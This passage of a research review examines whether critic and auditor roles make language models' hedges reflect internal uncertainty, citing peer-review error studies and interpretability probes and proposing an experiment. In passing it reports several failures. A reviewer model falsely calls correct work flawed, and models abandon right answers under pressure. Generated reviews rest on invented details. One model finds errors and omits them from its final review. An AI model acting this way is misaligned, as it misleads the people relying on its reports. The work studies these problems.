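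They then preceded the task with a finished exchange in which the model had audited and repaired a different solution. The false alarm rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length. The criterion shifted in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and the shift remained significant after statistical correction in 13. No change in d′ remained significant, although that test was only half as sensitive. Two auditors with identical instructions can express different amounts of doubt because of what came earlier in the conversation.

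A model in a critic role can doubt too little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined critics that respond to another model's proposed answer. In every pairing of models, the critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. In most of the wrong endorsements, the critic accepted the proposer's framing without checking it.

### Planted errors and clean copies

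Planted errors are a more reliable standard for judging a critic than reviewers' opinions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues inserted 357 errors into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included altered numbers, faulty equations and misquoted sources. The researchers also had each system review a copy of every paper without the inserted errors.

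One prompt was a single sentence asking for a report "as if you were a journal referee", and the other gave 978 lines of detailed instructions on what to check. On the machine learning papers, the long prompt raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 64 to 81 percent. On the clean copies, the model's objections fell from 131 to 69, and the number judged clearly false fell from 12 to 9. A lower threshold for objecting would have increased both detections and objections, so better checking is the more likely explanation.

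The long prompt didn't always help this much. On the astrophysics papers, it raised GPT-5.5's detection rate by less than one point, though the share of its objections that were false fell from 8.7 to 3.4 percent. For Claude Opus 4.7, detection on those papers rose from 37 to 53 percent, and the share of false objections rose from 1.0 to 5.2 percent. These shares of false objections can't serve as F in the formula for d′, because F is the share of sound passages that were flagged.

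The clearest comparison involved Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs. With the same model and tools, switching from the one-sentence prompt to the long one raised detection from 29 to 61 percent in astrophysics and from 34 to 73 percent in machine learning, while the share of false objections fell in both fields. In the astrophysics runs, the agent wrote and ran 21 multi-line programs to check the papers under the long prompt and none under the one-sentence prompt, where it only read the paper and replied. Instructions can therefore improve a critic's sensitivity when they change what it does before it reaches a verdict.

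A single sentence about checking can raise error detection. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and tested two open models. An instruction to cross-check the paper's claims raised detection from 12.1 to 22.2 percent. A detection counted only if the review identified both the place and the nature of the error, so vague criticism would not have counted. But Alharbi gives no false-alarm rate, and the instruction may also have produced more unfounded objections.

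In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best system caught 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information, which leave nothing on the page to object to. Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

A model can notice an error and still not object to it. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested its own reviewing system and several others on 115 papers with one planted error each. Its system did best but mentioned only 27 percent of the errors. It had identified some of the others in its working log but left them out of the final review. Researchers who read only the final review would count these as errors the model never doubted.

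None of these planted-error studies includes a condition without a reviewer role. They compare one kind of reviewer with another, so they can't show how much of a reviewer's doubt comes from the role.

### Do models copy the usual objections?

If a critic role mainly reproduces the style of skeptical writing, its objections should resemble those reviewers usually make, but the evidence for this is mixed. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 conference papers in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. Complaints about clarity were less common in nearly all the models' reviews than in the human ones, by up to 20 percentage points, while complaints about reproducibility were more common for several models, by up to 13 points. The models' reviews were mostly two to three times as long as the human ones and used a more standardized vocabulary.

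Most of the models also stated higher confidence in their reviews than human reviewers did, including some that gave lower ratings. GPT-5.4, for example, rated ICLR papers about half a point below the human average on a ten-point scale. Harsh criticism is therefore a poor sign that a reviewer has low confidence in its verdict.

*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) classified the weaknesses and questions in human and model reviews of ICLR papers. People more often criticized a paper's scientific framing and suggested how to revise it. Models more often wrote explicitly structured arguments and connected several parts of a paper in one question. The study also tested, on a sample of 600 papers, a prompt that told models to review like experts and emphasized the importance of the problem, the match between claims and evidence, and the paper's contribution. The prompt narrowed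 some of the gaps but mainly strengthened the models' own habits.

These results are evidence against simple copying of human reviewers, but models may have their own reviewing style. This complicates the equation for hedging, in which s measures how much human skeptics hedge each kind of claim and g is the weight on human practice. A model that follows its own habits could have a low g even if its hedges are unrelated to its confidence.

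*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) looked for limitations that a paper's authors had not admitted. It reports that general models focus on methodology and scope, much as authors do when they list their own limitations, and mostly neglect theory, reproducibility and fairness. The models in Li and colleagues' study did make many complaints about reproducibility, but the prompt named it as one of six aspects to assess, and a heading in a prompt can be enough to produce an objection.

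In *Tree-of-Concerns*, a single skeptic told to reason step by step found 33 percent of the known limitations in its first ten objections, compared with 19 percent for a model given a plain request. More of the skeptic's objections also matched a known limitation (22.5 percent against 14.4), so it was doing more than adding doubts. But the two prompts differed in both role and reasoning instructions, so the role alone may not explain the improvement. The test also included no papers without limitations as controls.

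If a model's objections match the usual topics of criticism, that suggests imitation but doesn't prove it, because some flaws are common. Suppose 50 of 100 papers lack a proper baseline, the simpler method that a new one should be compared with. One reviewer complains about baselines in 45 of those papers and in 5 of the others. A second reviewer complains about them in 25 of those papers and in 25 of the others. Both raise the objection 50 times, so their topic profiles are identical, but the first has a d′ of about 2.6 and the second has a d′ of 0. We can only tell them apart by checking each objection against the paper it concerns.

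Such comparisons do reveal objections that are typical of the genre but don't apply to the paper. In Alharbi's study, half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the model had not received. The review form had a field for criticizing figures, with an instruction to write "not assessable" if there were none.

In *TADDLE*, Duan and Li (2026) produced good and bad reviews by giving models nine reviewer personas, such as one that tends to misread trends in figures. They describe the typical failure as a long, well-organized review that rests on invented details. For instance, it might claim that a method doesn't extend to a problem that the paper's appendix covers at length. They retrained four detectors that rely on surface features such as length and politeness. None was more accurate than labeling every review as sound, which was right for 69 percent of the 90 test reviews.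 Their own system, which checks reviews against the papers, reached 90 percent.

### Finding its own mistakes

Self-criticism provides the strongest evidence that a model's doubts can draw on internal signals. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. The request was neutral and assigned no critical role.

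Gemma accepted 98 percent of its right answers but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. Its d′ was 1.67, so it could tell the two apart fairly well. Its criterion, with objections counted as flags, was 1.34, so it objected only when the evidence was strong. When it could then answer again, its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent.

The researchers trained a probe on the line break after the answer, where earlier work had found a stored evaluation. Across all answers, the probe predicted whether Gemma would accept the answer with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of token probabilities, stated confidence and actual correctness. Among wrong answers alone, the probe reached between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the analysis, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of the other signals. Token probabilities alone did no better than chance on these wrong answers.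 The line break comes before the request to check the answer, so the network had largely formed its verdict before it received that request.

Patching showed that this information can affect the verdict. When the researchers removed the information about the answer from the input, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on a sample of 1,000 questions. Restoring one layer's activations at the line break raised it to 0.89. Disrupting the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. The main results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B.

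These AUROCs measure how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well the verdict matches the facts. The probe was much weaker at predicting whether a revised answer would be right, with an AUROC of only 0.61 among wrong answers that Gemma changed, though the model's outward signals were no better than chance.

A critic role could be useful even if it changed only the criterion. Of 1,000 answers like Gemma's, about 245 are wrong, and the model flags roughly 78 of those along with 15 right ones. If a role lowered the criterion to 0 and left d′ at 1.67, the model would flag about 196 wrong answers and 153 right ones. It would catch many more errors, but only 56 percent of its flags would be justified, down from 84 percent. No one has tested whether a critic role has this effect on Gemma, or whether the extra objections would still follow the signal at the line break.

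Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers from other sources than at rejecting its own. Its d′ was 2.57 for plausible wrong answers from other sources and 5.08 for unrelated ones, and it was less inclined to accept them. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a model's own mistakes are the wrong answers to which it assigned the highest probability.

### How models react to criticism

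An auditor that writes out its objections has them in its context when it reaches a verdict. Studies of advice give some idea of how those objections might affect the verdict. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the two options, so their results concern an internal measure and not only wording.

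When an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, an ideal reasoner multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by (1 − a)/a. If its confidence starts at 0.80 and the adviser is right 70 percent of the time, the odds fall from 4 to about 1.7 and confidence falls to 0.63. On average, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after disagreement, but only 1.1 times as far after agreement. In this example, a drop 2.58 times as large would lower confidence to 0.37, and the model would switch answers.

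Even when the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than chance, Gemma switched its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. Some of this switching was ordinary variation between samples, since the model couldn't see its first answer in these trials.

In a 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed its answer in 13 percent of trials when it could see its first answer, compared with 33 percent when it could not. This effect disappeared when they attributed the same answer to another model. They conclude that models can seem both stubborn and easily swayed because they favor their own visible answers but also overreact to contradiction.

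The first bias would make a critic too lenient toward its own earlier answer. The second could make it too harsh once it had written an objection, if the model treats its own objections like advice from someone else. Its confidence would then really change, as the changed-confidence account proposes, but more because there was an objection than because the objection was good. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model reviewed another's correct solution to a geometry problem and confidently called the reasoning flawed. The model that had solved the problem then changed its answer from 17 to 7.

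Merely suggesting that something is wrong can have a similar effect. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) asked models "Are you sure?" after correct answers, and GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20. In further tests on two models, the reversals came from telling the model that its earlier answer was wrong. Criticizing its reasoning without saying this caused none. *Knowing When to Critique* (2025) added the instruction "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to eight reasoning methods, and all eight performed worse because the instruction prompted corrections even when the answer needed none. Telling an auditor model that a text contains errors may likewise lead it to find fault with a text that has none.

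## How can one test whether a given skeptical role carries information?

To find out where a critic's doubts come from, researchers have to compare its hedges with the model's own uncertainty, claim by claim, and then change that uncertainty to see whether the hedges change too. Counting the errors the critic catches doesn't show the source of its doubts. Published methods cover most of the steps in this test, and the experiment proposed here combines them. The full version needs an open model because researchers have to read and change its activations.

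### Choosing the claims

The claims must separate the model's uncertainty, u, from the usual human hedging on the topic, s. Four groups of claims can do this:

| | Topic that people rarely hedge | Topic that people often hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Model is sure | The capital of Australia | Whether hand-washing reduces stomach infections |
| Model is unsure | The year a small town's first railway station opened | Whether a little-studied supplement improves sleep |

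One way to find obscure facts is to sort questions by the popularity of their subjects, as Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) did in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, where they used the top and bottom fifths of PopQA. For settled facts in contested subjects, researchers could use some of the questions that von Klinski and colleagues wrote for conspiracy theorists, such as whether the Moon landing took place on a film set. A human panel would still have to rate s, because people don't hedge every contested topic, and few reference books hedge about whether the Moon landing happened.

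Obscure questions also tend to contain different words from familiar ones. Ghosh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of each question to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In nine of 11 tests on factual questions, it did at least as well as a probe of the layer where information about that disagreement first appeared. A model could therefore seem to track its uncertainty when it is only reacting to rare words. Testers can reduce this problem by pairing each obscure claim with a familiar one in the same sentence pattern, such as claims about when two railways opened.

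Removing information from a question can raise a model's uncertainty while the topic stays the same. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) wrote a complete and an incomplete version of 142 questions, for example by replacing Geronimo's name with "this chief" in a question about his tribe. When five models attempted an answer, their error rate rose from 39 percent on the complete questions to 52 percent on the incomplete ones. But they hedged 22 percent of their wrong answers to the complete questions and 27 percent to the incomplete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This method would make a useful second test, provided that the scorers count requests for the missing information separately, since an auditor who asks "Which chief?" is making a fair objection.

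### Measuring confidence before the first hedge

The model would first judge each claim "True" or "False" in one word, with no role assigned. Researchers would record the probabilities of the two words, the agreement among 20 sampled answers to the underlying question, and the output of a correctness probe at the last token of the claim. They would then repeat the measurements under each role.

Researchers must save the activations before the model writes anything. In an early version of their program, Ghosh and colleagues accidentally kept recording while the model generated its answer. In a study of hedging, that mistake could give a probe access to the hedges it is supposed to predict.

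The probe must also respond to the claim and not only to the difficulty of the question. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia and colleagues gave a confidence measure the difficulty of each question but no information about the answer, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.83. In their tests on real models, a probe at the end of the question gave different answers the same confidence, while a probe at the end of the answer could distinguish some of them. Researchers can check whether a probe responds to the claim by changing the date in a familiar claim to a wrong one, which should lower the estimated chance that the claim is true. The main analysis would use only true claims, because firmly rejecting a false claim is not hedging.

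Log-odds are a better measure than probabilities of whether a role changed the model's confidence, because probabilities close to 0 or 1 can hide large changes. If a role lowers the probability of "True" from 0.9999 to 0.99, the log-odds fall by half, from 9.2 to 4.6. Sampling has a similar limit, since even if all 20 answers agree, the model might give a different answer up to 14 percent of the time, at the 95 percent confidence level. When Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) grouped sampled answers by meaning in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, many questions produced only one group. They told the model doing the grouping to ignore hedges, which avoids treating a vague answer as agreement with everything.

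### Checking the probe under each role

A probe that works with no role may fail under an auditor prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues tested one that reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.90 when true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from a character, but it fell to 0.33, worse than chance, when both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt. Researchers should therefore check that the probe can still separate correct from incorrect verdicts when both follow the same auditor prompt.

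The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained partly on conflicting instructions reached 0.98 in the same test, so researchers could train their own probes this way. But passing tests for known problems does not guarantee that a probe will work. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for confounding factors almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.17 when both answers were given under the character prompt.

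A probe for this experiment should also learn from claims like those the auditor will judge, because *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes trained on one task generally don't work on others. Ghosh and colleagues required each probe to beat both their word-based classifier and probes trained on shuffled labels. They also tested a probe at the network's input, which should perform at about chance because the final token there carries no information about the question.

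### Roles and controls

The main comparison would include five conditions: no role, a critic, an auditor, a confident expert, and an irrelevant role, such as a retired gardener. The role prompts would be the same length, and every condition would include the same request to express uncertainty in words. Each role needs several wordings so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual phrase.

The gardener controls for the effect of adding any identity to a prompt. Sadi and colleagues found that models wrote answers about 45 percent longer when users described themselves as patients, physicians or researchers than when they gave no identity. Those identities belonged to the user, but giving the model a role could have a similar effect. Longer answers have room for more hedges, so the model should begin each audit with one length-limited sentence about the claim.

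The main hedge score would come from the audit's first sentence, because hedges affect everything the model writes after them. To measure this effect, researchers could remove the hedge from that sentence, have the model continue from there, and compare the rest of the audit with the original.

Each audit would run in a new conversation, since earlier audits can shift a model's criterion. Half the prompts would put the role before the claim and half after it, because a role that comes later can't change the evaluation already stored at the claim.

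### Scoring hedges without knowing the role

The simplest way to find hedges is with a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list that includes "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and ignores a match if a word such as "not" appears within the three preceding tokens. This method would work poorly for audits because it would miss "not established" and would count a "may" that the auditor only quoted from the claim.

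Researchers should delete phrases such as "as an auditor" from the opening sentence, then have scorers who haven't seen the role prompt rate how likely the sentence makes the claim sound. Yeh and colleagues used three small language models as scorers. Each model rated every sentence three times and was told to consider only tone and wording. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings.

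Those instructions would need changes for audits, because scorers following them give a high confidence score to a firm statement that there isn't enough information. "The evidence does not establish this claim" would therefore count as confident, although it expresses doubt about the claim.

The scorers were also told to rate sentences without hedges near 100, but people don't always do so. In the ratings that Tao and colleagues collected, five people gave an unhedged sentence about where two people first met an average of 78, which is 0.22 instead of 0 on the scale for h. A comparison between roles should therefore use the same scorers throughout.

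Agreement between scorers doesn't prove that they are measuring the right thing. Sadi and colleagues had two people rate answers without knowing which model wrote them. When the researchers checked the ratings of correctness, they found 247 replies that only asked for clarification or declined to answer. The raters had marked most of these as wrong answers. Both raters had made the same mistake, so their agreement didn't reveal it.

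If a language model judges whether an audit is correct, its verdict may also depend on the auditor's tone. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 504 conference papers in confident and hesitant styles while trying to preserve their content. All six language models tested as reviewers favored the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40 percent of the papers and the hesitant version higher for 6 percent. Adding hedges to confident versions lowered the scores from all three models tested this way.

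Human judges may be less affected by hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that people judged answers with 87.3 percent accuracy without added markers and 87.0 percent with hedges. The simplest solution is to use no judge and compare a one-word verdict with the known answer. If the study needs a judge, researchers can check that it reaches the same decision on hedged and unhedged versions of the same audit.

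They should also confirm that the scoring method can detect hedges that follow confidence. Yeh and colleagues developed a system that rewrites an answer with hedges chosen to match a given confidence level. It could turn a set of plain verdicts into text whose hedges are known to follow u. If the scores for that text don't rise with u, a flat result for the auditor would be weak evidence that its hedges don't follow u.

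### Fitting the hedging equation

The hedging equation can compare two conditions if it includes a variable R, which is 0 with no role and 1 under the skeptical role:

h = a + b·u + g·s + R·(Δa + Δb·u + Δg·s)

Here Δa, Δb and Δg are the changes that the role makes to the original coefficients, and u is the uncertainty measured with no role. Each claim appears in both conditions, so differences between claims that affect both conditions equally cancel out. The analysis should also allow for differences between role wordings, so that a few unusual prompts don't look like a general effect.

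Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is held at its average and the fitted lines are

No role: h = 0.15 + 0.40u

Skeptic: h = 0.55 + 0.10u

| | u = 0.1 | u = 0.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Skeptic | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.07 |

The skeptic hedges more on both claims, but its hedging is a weaker sign of which one the model is unsure of. If hedging at a given u varies with a standard deviation of 0.15, a reader comparing the hedging on the two claims would pick the uncertain one about 91 percent of the time with no role and 63 percent of the time under the skeptical role. Δa is 0.40 and Δb is −0.30, so the result contradicts the tracking account.

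Changed confidence can't explain the whole increase either. On the no-role line, even complete uncertainty (u = 1) produces only 0.55, slightly less than the skeptic's 0.56 on the claim the model was surest of. At u = 0.1, the skeptic adds 0.37 on average, and it may spread these extra hedges evenly across plain and contested topics. If it instead adds 0.20 to plain topics and 0.54 to contested ones, it follows human practice more closely, and Δg is positive.

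With this much variation and 200 claims, half at each value of u, the standard error of Δb would be about 0.04. A change of −0.30 would be easy to detect, but a change of −0.05 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

A limit in the hedge scores could produce the same pattern. Tao and colleagues had people rate a sentence beginning "I cannot confirm", and its average rating was 35, which converts to h = 0.65. Suppose that scorers never go higher, and that the skeptic's true line is 0.55 + 0.40u, as steep as with no role. Its scores would then be 0.59 and 0.65 instead of 0.59 and 0.87, a difference of only 0.06, even though the skeptic still followed its uncertainty. Researchers could rule this out by showing scorers two audits from the same role and asking which sounds more doubtful, because such comparisons have no upper limit.

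Numerical ratings can have the same problem. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, 87 percent of the confidence ratings were 90 or higher on a scale of 100. The model's choice of whether to answer revealed differences among these highly rated cases, since it declined to answer in 27 percent of them when a wrong answer lost two points and a right one earned only one.

Averages across subjects can mislead in the opposite direction. In that study, the raw correlation between stated confidence and a probe's output was 0.09. After the researchers calibrated both measures separately for each model and question set, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83, mostly because some sets were harder than others. The slope b should therefore be estimated by comparing claims on the same subject.

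### Changing the confidence signal

Even a steep slope doesn't prove that internal confidence causes the hedges, because something else about the claims could affect both. The swap experiment by Kumaran and colleagues could test this. Researchers would take the activations at the end of a claim the model is unsure of, insert them at the end of a claim it is sure of, and see whether the auditor hedges more. As a control, they would also swap activations between two claims the model is similarly confident in.

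Researchers could measure hedging as the difference between two logits, such as those of "may" and "reduces" after the words "Regular hand-washing". This avoids the upper limit of the hedge scores and doesn't depend on anything the model writes later.

In another invented example, when the model has no role, inserting a low-confidence signal raises the relative logit of "may" by 1.2, and the control swap raises it by 0.2. The effect of confidence is the difference, 1.0. If the changes under the auditor role are 0.3 and 0.2, the effect falls to 0.1, and confidence barely influences the choice of word.

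If the swap has little effect on hedging under the role, that result is informative only if the swap does change hedging without the role. Researchers should also check whether the swap still changes the model's confidence rating under the role. If the rating changes but the hedging doesn't, the auditor's hedges no longer depend on a signal that the model still uses. If neither changes, the model may be storing its evaluation at other tokens.

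Steering provides a second test. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found nearly unrelated directions for accuracy and stated confidence, so researchers should steer each one separately. If hedges change only with the stated-confidence direction, they may agree with the model's ratings without showing which claims are likely to be wrong. The directions must also work under the auditor prompt. Cheng and colleagues built confidence directions from three rating scales and found that steering with them had similar effects. A study of roles could make the same comparison between directions built with and without the auditor prompt.

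Testing the character account requires one more condition, in which the prompt says the auditor has read every trial on the subject. A control prompt would say the auditor has read every trial on an unrelated subject. If the first prompt reduces hedging and the second doesn't, the hedges depend partly on what the character is supposed to know.

### What each result would mean

| Result | Account it supports | Check before accepting it |
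|---|---|---|
| The auditor adds hedges mainly to claims the model was already unsure of, and swapping the confidence signal changes them | Tracking | Rare words in the claims don't explain the pattern |
| It adds hedges to every claim or mainly to contested topics, and the swap has little effect | Register | The hedge scores have not reached their upper limit |
| Internal confidence falls under the role, and hedging rises by the amount the no-role line predicts | Changed confidence | The probe still works under the role, and the gardener doesn't cause the same fall |
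| Hedging depends on what the auditor has supposedly read, while the probe's estimate stays the same | Character | The prompt about an unrelated subject has no such effect |
| The gardener adds as many hedges as the auditor | None of the four in particular | The prompts have equal length and the same request to express uncertainty |

A real model will probably produce a mixture of these results. For example, an auditor might add some hedges to everything and a few more to claims it is unsure of. Estimating the size of each coefficient would then be more informative than choosing between the accounts.

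Varying the position of the role prompt helps to interpret a mixture. If the auditor hedges equally whether the role comes before or after the claim, the hedges can be explained without assuming that the role changed the model's evaluation at the end of the claim. This inference applies only to the opening sentence.

### Testing with text alone

Researchers can't see the activations or token probabilities of many commercial models. The service that Sadi and colleagues used returned no probabilities for any of their five models, even though the models were open. Researchers can still estimate u by asking the underlying question 20 times with no role and measuring how often the answers agree. Using a standard measure called resolution, Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples separated questions the model got right from those it got wrong about twice as well as stated confidence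 did. Sampling cost about ten times as much to run.

The rest of the basic experiment needs only text. It uses the same claims, the five conditions and both positions for the role, and the scorers don't know which prompt produced each audit. Liu and Cohan used a language model to extract hedges and checked 300 results by hand. The model found every hedge, and 97 percent of what it marked was correct. Researchers should also count sentences without hedges.

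A test can include a scored decision as well as the auditor's written critique. The auditor could either accept a claim or pass, gaining one point for accepting a true claim, losing two for accepting a false one, and scoring zero for passing. Accepting has a positive expected score only if the claim has more than a two-thirds chance of being true. An auditor that hedges heavily but still accepts the claim may be hedging as a matter of style.

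Text alone can't distinguish the changed-confidence account from the character account, because answers could vary more under the role on either account. Asking for an ordinary verdict after the audit doesn't settle the question either, because the audit is still in the context and can influence the reply.

A user who only wants to know whether a particular auditor prompt is useful can run a smaller test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model's samples agree completely on 30 claims and disagree on another 30. With no role, the model hedges on 6 of the first group and 15 of the second, so the presence of a hedge has an AUROC of 0.65 for identifying the uncertain claims. With the auditor prompt, it hedges on 27 and 29, and the AUROC falls to 0.53. A user who got this result should look at how strongly the auditor hedged, not whether it did. A colleague could sort the 60 audits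 from least to most doubtful without seeing the sampled answers. If the two groups were still thoroughly mixed, the auditor's hedges would not help the user decide which claims to check first.
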